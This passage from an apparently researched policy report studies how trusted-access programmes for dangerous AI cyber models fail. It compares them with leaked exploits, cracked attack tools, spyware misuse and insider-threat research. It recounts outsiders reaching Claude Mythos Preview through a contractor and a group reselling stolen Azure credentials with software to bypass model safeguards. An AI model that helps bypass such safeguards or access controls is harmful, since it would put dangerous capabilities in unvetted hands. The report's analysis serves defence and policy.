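Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to a US Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The Treasury did not name the user. On the day of the sentencing, it sanctioned the broker, its owner and several associates. One associate is an alleged member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals.

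When Williams pleaded guilty, the US attorney said foreign hackers had "likely used" the exploits against many victims, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Prosecutors named no victim. Williams' lawyer argued that the tools were commercial, not classified, that his client had chosen those least likely to cause harm, and that nothing proved he knew a government would get them. This defense is hard to reconcile with his conduct, because the broker publicly advertised the Russian government as a customer, and Williams kept selling after he noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to the Russians.

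A set of iPhone exploits called Coruna may be part of the same story. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how the toolkit, which contains 23 exploits, changed hands during 2025:

- In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites.
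- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites, to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

Two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of the Coruna toolkit (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*). The company did not respond to a request for comment. The mobile security firm iVerify also thinks the toolkit may be American (Nextgov, 2026, *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says*).

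Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) says it seems that a Trenchant employee sold Coruna to the Russian government. This is plausible because the dates fit, but no public evidence links the eight components Williams sold to Coruna. Google's researchers said it was unclear how the toolkit spread, and the first user they saw was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian agency. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, concluded that the same author wrote core exploits in Coruna and in a spying campaign that Kaspersky exposed in 2023. If so, the tools had been in use for years and could have leaked at several points.

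However the tools spread, their use became less controlled at each step, going from chosen targets to anyone with an old phone. The latest iPhone software was not vulnerable, so Apple's ordinary updates had already protected most people who installed them. The criminals relied on owners who had not updated for nearly two years. Franceschi-Bicchierai asked Apple and Google whether anyone had warned them about the flaws exploited by the tools Williams sold, and neither answered. A warning would have let them fix the flaws, but it would also have made the exploits worthless to the allied governments still using them.

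Google Threat Intelligence Group also found a second iPhone toolkit, DarkSword, in the hands of several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups from November 2025. One of them was the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna.

### The NSA's tools and WannaCry

The best-known theft of hacking tools is older and much more destructive. From the summer of 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. The most damaging release came on 14 April 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions. It included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows.

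Four weeks later, somebody used that exploit to spread WannaCry, ransomware that passed from one computer to another on its own. It hit computers in at least 150 countries. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* puts the number of computers at more than 300,000. Another attack, NotPetya, followed in June. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

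NSA staff have security clearances, the form of vetting with the lowest known rate of harm. Nobody has publicly established whether the Shadow Brokers had help from an insider, exploited a careless one, or broke in from outside, so the case can't be counted for or against clearances. It does show that honest staff are not enough. The low rate of espionage among cleared people measures how many betray secrets, but the damage from WannaCry depended on whether the agency could stop anyone at all from getting its tools.

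After learning of the theft, the NSA tried to limit the damage by telling Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry. This was close to the best response available once the tool had been stolen, but hundreds of thousands of computers remained exposed because their owners had not installed the update. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the theft to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). The comparison is unfair in that a software update can disarm a stolen hacking tool, but it also understates the problem, because the theft of a tool is harder to notice than a missing missile.

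A hacking tool may also spread without being stolen. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that an espionage group was using a version of one NSA tool from March 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. It is unknown how the group got the tool, but it may have found it in an NSA attack and rebuilt it. If so, an agency can leak a tool by using it, even if all its employees are loyal and its computers are secure. The risk is narrower for vetted users of AI models. When a tester uses an exploit on a client's network, somebody else may be able to copy it from the traces it leaves, but they don't get the model that wrote it.

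### Products for simulated attacks

Security testers need software that behaves like a real attacker's, and several companies sell it. These products are probably the closest commercial precedent for trusted access to AI. Both attackers and defenders can use them, private sellers decide who may buy them, and the customers are much the same firms that now apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for access.

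Cobalt Strike, first sold in 2012, is the most widely known of these tools. Its owner, the American company Fortra, screens buyers. Criminals mostly used copies with the licence checks removed instead of applying to buy it, and by 2022 Google researchers had found leaked copies of 34 versions. In 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware families that used such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

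This could happen even if Fortra's customers were honest. Once a single copy of a product leaks, people who were never screened can use it, and screening thousands of honest users doesn't protect anyone from them.

Fortra, Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations obtained an American court order in 2023 that let them disrupt the servers behind the illegal copies. In June 2024 police forces in several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which shut down 593 of them by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% in two years. That is better than one might expect for software that nobody can recall, but it came more than a decade after the product's launch. Fortra's figure also counts only copies that researchers could see, and some criminals had moved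 to other products.

One of these was Brute Ratel. Chetan Nayak, a former employee of the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike, began selling it in late 2020 and checked that each buyer was a real business. In 2022 the news site BleepingComputer reported that ransomware criminals had set up fake American companies to pass this check, which is an example of infiltration. Nayak said that in another case a customer's employee had leaked a licence. Nayak identified and revoked it.

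That September, a copy that needed no licence began to circulate on criminal forums, and revoking licences was no longer much use. Within about two years, one small product had failed through infiltration, an insider at a customer, and copying. Nayak could respond to the first two by improving his checks and cancelling licences, but he had no comparable response to copying. This is a fairly strong argument for AI developers to keep their most dangerous models on their own servers, where a thief with a leaked password can use a model but can't take a copy of it.

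### Spyware for approved governments

Spyware companies sell to governments, which are hard to refuse and even harder to punish. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which lets a government read almost everything on a target's phone. Before each sale, NSO reviews the customer's human rights record and Israel's defence ministry must license the export, so both approve the sale knowing who the customer is.

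NSO's customers used its Pegasus spyware against journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. In 2019 WhatsApp found that attackers had used NSO's technology against about 1,400 WhatsApp users in roughly two weeks, including at least 100 journalists, human rights activists and other members of civil society. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2024 a federal judge found NSO itself liable for the WhatsApp attacks.

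NSO publishes more about its own enforcement than most companies in the trade. Its transparency reports contain these figures:

| Period | Customers NSO cut off over misuse | Cost to NSO, by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to mid-2021 | 5 disconnected after investigations | More than $100 million |
| 2022 to 2023 | 6 suspended or terminated | $57 million |
| 2024 | 1 cut off, after three investigations | Not given |

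NSO had 60 customers in 2021. If that number stayed about the same, NSO cut off about 1.5% of its customers a year in the first period, 5% a year in the second and just under 2% in 2024. The lowest of these rates is more than twice the yearly rate of misconduct among financial advisers. Each NSO customer is also a whole agency with many possible targets.

These rates measure enforcement, however, so they have the same problems as the counts of disciplined doctors. The jump after 2021 could mean that customers behaved worse or that NSO, by then blacklisted, had become more anxious to look strict. No outsider can check, because NSO doesn't name the customers. NSO has also said that it can't see whom customers target in real time, and that it examines their records when it receives a complaint. Complaints tend to come from outsiders, such as Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of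 Toronto that examines victims' phones. Targets who never suspect anything won't complain, so NSO's figures are best read as a minimum.

Paragon, another Israeli company, tried to avoid NSO's reputation by saying that it sold only to democracies and forbade the targeting of journalists. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had been used to target about 90 people, including journalists and activists. One was Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy within about a week of the announcement.

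The Italian case is a real example of the dispute described earlier between buyer and seller over what a tool is for. An Italian parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully spied on activists who helped migrants at sea, but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said the government had declined its offer of a way to find out. Citizen Lab later confirmed traces of Graphite on the phones of two other journalists. The public still doesn't know who ordered those attacks.

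Paragon could cut off the customer quickly because it still controlled the service. But it doesn't appear to have acted until another company made the matter public, and Italy's agencies kept the data they had already collected. Selling only to democracies evidently narrowed the list of customers but didn't control how they behaved. An AI developer that accepts government agencies as customers will face the same limit.

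### A rate from arms exports

Governments have checked the buyers of physical weapons for much longer. Through its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department investigates some of the foreign companies and agencies named in applications to export American arms. Embassy staff contact or visit them before or after the shipment to confirm that they ordered the goods, can keep them secure, and are using them as the licence allows.

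Roughly a fifth of completed checks have typically been unfavourable, according to the department's annual reports. Officials check only about one application in a hundred, and they choose cases by looking for warning signs, such as an unfamiliar middleman or an order too large for the buyer. The rate is therefore not directly comparable with the lower rates for doctors or police.

If officials check 1% of applications and a fifth of those checks are unfavourable, they find a problem in about 0.2% of all applications. That is a lower limit, because it assumes that every unchecked application is sound. The true share would be as high as 20% only if officials were no better than chance at choosing which applications to check. It is presumably much closer to 0.2%, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

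An unfavourable result can mean that the goods were diverted to an enemy, but also that the buyer refused to cooperate, kept poor records or had never heard of the order. Many checks happen before the goods leave the United States, so an unfavourable result often means that officials prevented the harm. The most applicable lesson for an AI developer is that follow-up checks on approved or nearly approved buyers regularly find something wrong. To estimate a base rate, the developer would need to check some members at random as well as the suspicious ones.

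### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

The first known failure of a trusted-access programme for AI came on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the announcement.

Nearly everything known about the group comes from that one Bloomberg report. Its members met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), this person seems to have helped the group get access, and the group used what it knew of Anthropic's habits to guess where the model was hosted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*,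 adds that some of that knowledge came from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts more weight on the contractor's credentials. All three were summarising Bloomberg, so their agreement on the main points doesn't independently confirm them.

Anthropic confirmed much less:

| Point | What Anthropic said in April | What rests on Bloomberg's report |
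|---|---|---|
| Whether it happened | It was investigating a report of unauthorised access | The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Route | The report concerned one of its outside vendors' systems | An employee of a contractor was involved |
| Start and duration | Nothing | From 7 April, and still continuing when Bloomberg published |
| Use | Nothing | Regular use out of curiosity, and no cyberattacks |
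| Effect on Anthropic | No evidence of any effect beyond the vendor's systems | Nothing that contradicts this |

Techopedia noted that Anthropic had also not said whether anyone had removed data. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The claim that the group did no harm has weaker support, because it comes from a source close to people who had a strong reason to make it. Anthropic could test the claim if it kept records of what the group asked the model, but it has not published any.

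In this report's terms, this was a leak. The contractor's employee may also have drifted, but that depends on what the person knew and intended, which is not public. Either way, the failure did not require any wrongdoing by Anthropic's chosen partners, the part of the programme that had received the most attention. The contractor had access because it helped to evaluate models, a job that exists partly to make them safer.

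David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. Wider access does make a leak more likely, but this one apparently came through a supplier rather than one of those companies. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model if a random online forum could. He offered no evidence for that, and curious amateurs with a friend inside may be at least as great a threat as a foreign spy without inside help.

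This incident was easier to contain than the older cases. Bloomberg's report described people using the model, not copying its files, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used. Trenchant could not do that with its exploits, nor could the NSA with its tools. It is less reassuring that a restricted model its developer had called too dangerous to release was apparently open to strangers for two weeks, and that the public first learned of it from a journalist. Anthropic may have known sooner, but it has not said so.

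### Resold access and the lack of a confirmed case

Outsiders can also buy access stolen from legitimate customers. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on its Azure cloud service. The group sold this access, along with software for bypassing the models' safeguards, and buyers used it to make abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. The customers' only fault was apparently leaving their credentials exposed. Microsoft revoked the access and obtained a court order to seize a website that the group relied on.

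Those were ordinary paying customers, not vetted defenders. But a login to a less restricted model would be worth more to a reseller, and because the credentials are familiar, the developer may at first notice only that a customer is using the model more. Resale also makes later investigation harder, because the requests under one member's name may come from dozens of strangers.

There is no public case of a verified member of OpenAI's or Anthropic's cyber programmes using the access to cause harm. The two most serious known incidents involved people and systems closer to the developers than those members are. The Mythos Preview incident involved a contractor's employee, and the July break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's own models.

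This absence is only mild evidence that the members are safe. By early December 2026, neither company's scheme had run for even a third as long as Williams sold exploits before he confessed. The companies may also have stopped misuse without announcing it. Neither appears to have published a count of members it has investigated and cut off, although NSO has published such a count.

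## What predicts which trusted people cause harm

No vetted AI user is publicly known to have turned harmful, so any warning signs have to come from other professions. The Chicago police are the best-measured case. Complaints against Chicago officers are public as far back as 1988, including the great majority that investigators did not uphold. Researchers also have a full list of officers, so they can compare those who caused harm with those who drew no complaints.

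### Ranking Chicago's officers by risk

Under a court-supervised agreement with the Illinois Attorney General, the Chicago Police Department must run a system to identify officers at high risk of misconduct. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) helped build it, and they describe similar models in *Predicting Police Misconduct*. They used 113,768 records, one for each officer in each year from 2010 to 2018. Each record listed the officer's complaints, uses of force, arrests, attendance and assignments over up to five years, and whether the officer committed misconduct in the following two years. For on-duty misconduct, they counted only complaints that investigators upheld, such as those about excessive force or wrongful arrest. About 1.9% of officers had such a complaint in a two-year period.

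Stoddard and colleagues' main model combines many decision trees. A single tree sorts officers into groups using a series of questions, such as whether an officer drew more than three complaints last year. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A model like this can fit its training data too closely, so testing it on the same officers would overstate its accuracy. They therefore divided the officers into three random groups, trained the model on two and tested it on the third, and rotated the groups until every officer had a score from a model trained without that officer's data. As a simpler alternative, they ranked officers by the number of complaints in the past two years.

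| How the riskiest 5% were chosen | Share of later on-duty offenders in that 5% | Share of later off-duty offenders in that 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 5% |
| Most complaints in the past two years | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Machine learning | 22.2% | 19.1% |

The off-duty column covers all complaints about matters such as domestic violence, drugs and fights, whether or not investigators upheld them. Both methods did much better than chance. But 78% of the officers who later committed misconduct on duty were outside the model's top 5%, and only 8.4% of those in it offended within two years.

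The number of complaints against an officer was more informative than the seriousness of any one of them. About 7% of officers had an upheld complaint from the past five years, and 3% of those later had another. When Stoddard and colleagues picked the same number of officers by total complaints, upheld or not, 5% later had an upheld complaint. Investigators uphold only about 3% of complaints about on-duty conduct, so ignoring the rest discards most of the evidence. In models built from complaints alone, counting only upheld complaints cut the share of later offenders ranked in the top 5% from 16.1% to 8.6%, not far above chance. The American Economic Association's *Good cop, bad cop* (2019) reports that many Chicago allegations failed because the person complaining would not sign a sworn statement, yet these allegations predicted later trouble as well as the sworn ones did.

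This is awkward for anyone who wants to treat staff fairly, because an unproven complaint may be false. Many police departments restrict or destroy such records. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig's policy brief *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024) reports that most early-warning systems also ignore this kind of evidence when choosing what to count, and that the choice often comes from guesswork or legal negotiation.

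The Chicago scores may partly reflect how busy officers are, because those who meet more people draw more complaints. Activity and assignment explained 41% of the variation in on-duty risk. When Stoddard and colleagues removed that part of the variation, 72% of the officers they had flagged stayed on the list. The officers who dropped off later offended at a higher rate than those who replaced them (10% against 6.3%).

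The records are also incomplete, because they contain only the misconduct that somebody reported and investigators upheld. If officers with influential friends escape punishment, a model trained on these records may partly learn which officers lack such friends. Chicago investigators upheld a much larger share of complaints from 2017, after the arrival of body cameras and during an overhaul of their agency. This let Stoddard and colleagues train one model on the older outcomes and one on the newer, then compare which officers each rated the riskiest in 2017. Of the officers whom only the newer model picked, 22.1% went on to offend, against 6.1% of those whom only the older one picked and 2.9% of the whole force. Weak investigations had hidden some of the riskiest officers, though the older records still helped identify others.

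### Why removing the riskiest few prevents so little

*How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) shows why dismissing the most harmful officers early would achieve less than expected, even if those few officers cause much of the harm.

Some of the concentration of complaints among a few officers comes from chance. In the five years to September 2017, 11,283 Chicago officers drew 2,566 complaints about force, and the 2% of officers with the most complaints accounted for 26.2% of them. When there are far fewer complaints than officers, a small group will always account for a large share. If five complaints fall on five different officers in a force of 1,000, 0.5% of officers account for all of them, even if every officer was equally likely to draw one. In Chalfin and Kaplan's simulation, which assigned Chicago's complaints to officers at random, the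 top 2% still received 18.3% of them.

They then simulated early dismissal. They took officers hired between 2000 and 2007, ranked them by complaints in their first 18 months, and replaced the worst 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking. Over the next ten years, simulated complaints about force fell by 6.0% and all complaints by 4.7%. Using five years of records raised the reductions to 16.5% and 13.2%, but the riskiest officers would have spent those five years on the job. The simulation includes only officers who still worked for the department in 2017, so it omits any already dismissed. They are probably too few to change the result much, since Chicago dismisses fewer than 0.2% of its officers a year.

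A short formula explains why these numbers are so low. Suppose a share s of the workforce causes harm at r times the average rate. Replacing those people with average ones removes a fraction s(r − 1) of all harm, because the replacements cause some harm too. For that fraction to be large, an employer has to find a group that is both big and much worse than average, which is hard because larger groups tend to be closer to the average.

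*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) found that the 1% of Chicago officers with the worst records of civilian complaints led to almost five times as many payouts per officer in civil-rights lawsuits as the average. With s at 1% and r at 5, replacing them would prevent about 4% of payouts. It would save only about 2% of the money paid out. The American Economic Association puts the saving at just over $6 million from 2009 to 2014, when Chicago paid out an average of $50 million a year.

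Chalfin and Kaplan's 10% is a larger group, but its officers are only slightly worse than average. Officers around the 90th percentile in their first 18 months received 2.76 complaints each over the next decade, compared with 1.67 for the median officer. That makes r about 1.6 and s(r − 1) about 6%. The machine-learning model does better because it uses each officer's full record and predicts only two years ahead. Its top 5% were about 4.4 times as likely as average to offend, so replacing all of them could prevent up to 17% of officers' on-duty offending if the department did this every year.

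Rozema and Schanzenbach recommend concentrating on the worst few officers, while Chalfin and Kaplan warn against expecting much from this. Their findings are compatible because a few officers are far riskier than the rest, but the others are so numerous that they still cause most of the harm. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox.

Prediction can still be worth paying for if acting on it is cheap. Stoddard and colleagues assumed that a training course would cut misconduct by 20%. They estimated that giving it to the 2% of officers with the most complaints would save Chicago about $550,000 more a year than giving it to a random 2%. Setting up the ranking would have a one-time cost of about $500,000. Chalfin and Kaplan add that officers may behave better when they know they are being watched, an effect their simulation leaves out.

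In a trusted-access scheme where one offender could do most of the damage, removing the 5% of members rated riskiest would prevent nearly all the harm or almost none, depending on whether that person was among them.

### Old records of doctors and gun buyers

The Chicago studies predict from a person's record in the job. Some evidence goes back further, to before the person was trusted at all.

*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared the student files of 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with those of 469 doctors who had attended the same three schools at about the same time and had no discipline on record. The staff who collected the information did not know which doctors had been disciplined. Unprofessional behaviour appeared in 39.1% of the disciplined doctors' files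 and 19.2% of the others'.

After adjustment for test scores, failed courses, specialty and sex, the odds ratio was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). An odds ratio compares how common something is in two groups, and 1 means no difference. For repeated irresponsibility as a student, such as missing clinics or failing to follow up on patients, the odds ratio was 8.5. That estimate is uncertain (interval 1.8 to 40.1) because it is based on only 20 disciplined doctors and four others. Low test scores and failed courses were much weaker predictors than conduct.

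The doctors were 44 on average when a board disciplined them, so their behaviour as students was still informative nearly two decades later. But most of the disciplined doctors had no unprofessional behaviour on file as students, and almost a fifth of the doctors with clean careers did. The most common violation was misuse of drugs or alcohol, so the study is better evidence about what predicts trouble in general than about what predicts betrayal.

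Criminal records are a stronger predictor, even among people who have passed a background check. Wintemute, Drake and colleagues (1998), in *Prior Misdemeanor Convictions as a Risk Factor*, followed 5,923 people under 50 who legally bought handguns in California in 1977. All had passed a check that excluded people convicted of felonies (more serious crimes) but generally allowed those with only misdemeanours. By the end of 1991, 50.4% of the buyers with an earlier misdemeanour had faced a new criminal charge, compared with 9.8% of those with no record.

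The first group was 7.5 times as likely to face a new charge, after adjustment for age, sex, race and time. This ratio is probably too high, because California had deleted many old and minor records, so the people whose records survived were likely to be at higher risk of reoffending than average. When Wintemute and colleagues assumed that buyers with deleted records behaved like those whose records qualified for deletion but survived, the ratio fell to 4.3. On the extreme assumption that none of the buyers with deleted records had offended again, it was 2.4.

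The risk rose with the number of convictions, as it did with the number of complaints in Chicago. Men with two or more convictions for violence were 15 times as likely as those with no record to face a charge of murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault. Even buyers with a single misdemeanour, involving neither violence nor a gun, were nearly five times as likely as those with no record to face a violent or gun-related charge. Minor offences can therefore help predict serious ones of a different kind.

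The prevention paradox applies here too. About 10% of the buyers under 50 had an earlier misdemeanour and 85% had no record. Multiplying those shares by each group's rate of new charges shows that buyers with a misdemeanour made up at most 37% of the later offenders in the two groups. Refusing all of them would still have let most of the later offenders buy guns.

Access to a weapon may matter as well as a person's criminal record. *Subsequent criminal activity among violent misdemeanants* compares people with violent misdemeanours who bought a handgun with similar people who tried to buy one and were refused. After adjustment for age, sex and criminal history, the buyers were more likely to be arrested for new gun or violent crimes, but not for other crimes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, access to the gun was part of the cause. A developer that grants access to a dangerous tool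 may similarly make harm more likely.

### People who stole defence secrets

Police complaints and handgun crimes are not much like the theft of a dangerous capability. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers closer cases, using public information on 83 people convicted of removing Defense Department material without permission, all arrested after November 1985. The researchers work at or with PERSEREC, the US defence research centre behind the espionage counts.

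| Finding | Number of the 83 |
|---|---|
| Showed at least one of ten warning behaviours or events | 65 |
| Had money as a motive | 40 |
| Acted oddly enough for somebody to notice before the arrest | 32 |
| Somebody reported what they had noticed | 23 |
| Told someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler | 21 |
| Had a setback at work that contributed to the decision | 20 |
| Sought a particular job or post in order to steal | 9 |
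| Acted under blackmail, real or perceived | 5 |

Money was the most common motive, but few of the thieves had visible money troubles. Jaros and colleagues conclude that greed mattered more than debt, so a credit check would have missed many of them. Their setbacks at work included demotions, lost clearances and refused leave. Blackmail was rare among the known cases.

Jaros and colleagues also checked the 83 against the government's official grounds for refusing a clearance. All of them matched at least one ground under the heading of mishandling protected information. This is nearly worthless as a predictor, because stealing documents is itself mishandling them, so the sign usually appears only after the crime has begun.

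The larger problem is that the study includes only offenders. Twenty of the 83 (24%) had a damaging setback at work, but nobody counted how many loyal employees had one. If 24% of them did too, the setback would have no predictive value. Papadakis and colleagues had a comparison group. Without it, they would have known only that 39% of disciplined doctors had behaved badly as students, not that other doctors had done so at half that rate.

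### The critical path and Bruce Ivins

Most research on insiders has the same gap, including the best-known theory of how they turn. Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers set it out in 2015 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. They call it the critical path, and it has four parts:

1. **Predisposition.** The person already has a vulnerability, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric disorder or poor social skills.
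2. **Stress.** Something goes wrong at work, at home or with money.
3. **Troubling behaviour.** The person starts to quarrel with colleagues, break security rules or hide contacts.
4. **A poor response by the organisation.** Managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly, or make it worse, for instance by humiliating the person or dismissing them without removing their access.

Risk grows as these accumulate. The theory fits well with the idea of drift, and with the Chicago finding that a pattern is more informative than any single event. Its last part, the organisation's own response, is something organisations can change even when they can't control an employee's divorce. But researchers developed the theory largely by working backwards through known cases. Many people have a difficult personality, a bad year and a quarrel with their manager, and never betray anyone. To test the theory,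 researchers would have to score a whole workforce in advance and then wait for serious insider crimes, which are so rare that this might take decades.

The case of Bruce Ivins is an example of a poor response. Ivins, a microbiologist, worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had done it alone. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council found that the science alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

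The warnings about Ivins are better established than his guilt. He had a long obsession with a women's student society and had broken into its houses. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman and wrote to a former colleague about his paranoia. A federal court allowed a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists to read his medical records, and in 2011 the panel reported that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The Army could have obtained the records that showed this but did not. Ivins kept his access to anthrax and helped examine the evidence after the attacks, much as Williams later oversaw Trenchant's inquiry into his own thefts.

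The panel read Ivins's file knowing what he was accused of, which makes old warnings look clearer than they were. But a described plan to poison someone is a serious warning even without hindsight, and it didn't reach anyone who could suspend his access. Someone also reported a concern in 23 of the 83 defence cases. Jaros and colleagues do not say how often those reports led to the arrest and how often managers failed to act on them.

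### Infiltration against drift

Only nine of the 83, about 11%, sought a job or post in order to steal. Jaros and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority became malicious after they joined. If so, even a perfect background check at hiring would have missed most of them.

The true share of infiltrators could be higher or lower. The study treats refusing promotion to keep access to secrets as an example of seeking a post in order to steal, but someone who became harmful years after joining might also do this, so the count of nine may be too high. It could also be too low, because infiltrators trained by a foreign intelligence service are probably harder to catch, and public sources may not reveal why someone applied for a job. Vetting also turns away some infiltrators, who then never appear in a study of insiders.

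People can also enter a trusted job inclined to dishonesty but with no plan to do harm. For their 2017 article, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked several hundred university students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. They could not detect individual lies, but a total far above what chance would produce suggested cheating. The students who seemed to cheat were more likely to want a government job. The game also had some bearing on real conduct, since government nurses with suspiciously high totals were more likely to be absent from work without a valid reason.

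*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), by Sebastian Barfort and colleagues, found the opposite in Denmark. The study used a similar game, and the more honest students preferred public service. The less honest ones cared more about money and preferred private firms, which pay better in Denmark. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants.

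Together, the two experiments suggest that the honesty of applicants depends on what a position offers them, although neither experiment caught an infiltrator and a student who lies about dice is very different from a spy. A government job that brings opportunities for bribes may attract people who would take them. By the same reasoning, access to a model that can break into well-defended networks will appeal to criminals more than ordinary security work does, and the appeal will grow as models become stronger.

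Infiltration is also much easier in a trusted-access scheme than in an intelligence agency. A spy who wants a clearance may need years of education, employment and investigation. Criminals who wanted the attack tool Brute Ratel only had to set up fake companies. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within days. Infiltrators therefore probably make up more than 11% of the people who will turn harmful in such schemes. Drift will still matter, especially among employees of large approved companies, who get access through their job and may not have thought of misusing it when they were hired.

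### What an AI company could observe

The people best placed to see most of these signs are not the developers who grant access.

| Sign | Strength of the evidence | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Many minor complaints or rule violations | Strong for police, with a comparison group | The developer, for use of its own models; employers and clients for the rest |
| Earlier convictions | Strong for gun buyers, with a comparison group | Anyone who runs a criminal-record check |
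| Irresponsibility during training | Moderate for doctors, with a comparison group | Schools and former employers |
| A setback at work | Weak, from offenders only | The employer |
| Remarks to friends or colleagues | Weak, from offenders only | Friends and colleagues |
| Greed or a new grievance | Weak, from offenders only | Hardly anyone, until the person acts on it |

The developer's main advantage is its logs, which record each time a user hits a filter, requests something outside the approved purpose, or logs in from an unexpected place. The nearest equivalent for the Chicago police is the unproven complaint, which is informative mainly when an officer has many of them. If AI users resemble police officers in this respect, a developer should count each user's small incidents, including those it investigated and dismissed. It would also need a way for outsiders to complain, because when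 a user attacks a network, the network's owner may be the only one who knows.

A count for each organisation would be less useful, since one risky employee could go unnoticed among hundreds of careful ones. Staff at some organisations also share one account, as the three BlackCat attackers did, so the developer can't tell whose behaviour it is counting.

Adjusting for how much work someone does is harder for AI companies than for the police. An honest tester who writes exploits all day will trigger more filters than a thief who needs only one. In Chicago, adjusting for activity hardly changed who was on the list, but there the risky behaviour was different from the work, since an officer can make many arrests without using excessive force. On the most permissive tiers, an attacker and a tester may make identical requests, and the difference is whether the target agreed.

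Nobody has yet shown that any pattern in these logs predicts harm. Each year's list of Chicago officers included about 240 who later offended, enough to train a model and test it on people it had never seen. A scheme with 20,000 users, with the two offenders a year estimated earlier, would take more than a century to collect as many cases as Papadakis and colleagues had. Meanwhile, a developer could try to predict something more common, such as confirmed breaches of its rules, and hope that the people who commit them are also the most likely to do serious harm. Minor convictions predicted violent ones in the handgun study, which gives that hope some support, but only by analogy.

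## How to vet applicants, and how much vetting can achieve

A developer vets applicants before it has any logs of their use, so it must decide from a few documents and statements whether to give a stranger a dangerous tool. Because very few applicants mean harm, even a fairly accurate check will flag many more honest people than dishonest ones.

### Why most people who fail a screening test are innocent

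The standard example is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily changes while someone answers questions. American security agencies use it to screen employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The committee assumed a test more accurate than real polygraphs and calculated the results at two settings.

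| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 1 in 20 |

The lenient setting clears nearly all the loyal employees but misses most of the spies. It classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% that a test would get right by passing everybody.

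The general formula needs three numbers. Let b be the base rate, s the share of harmful people whom the check flags, and f the share of harmless people whom it flags, known as the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged person is harmful is then

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

At the strict setting, s is 0.8, f is 0.16 and b is 0.001, so the result is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%. The table shows the results for the same test at different base rates. The last column counts only people who also fail a second, equally accurate check whose errors are independent of the first's.

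| Base rate | Chance that someone who fails one check is harmful | Chance that someone who fails both is harmful |
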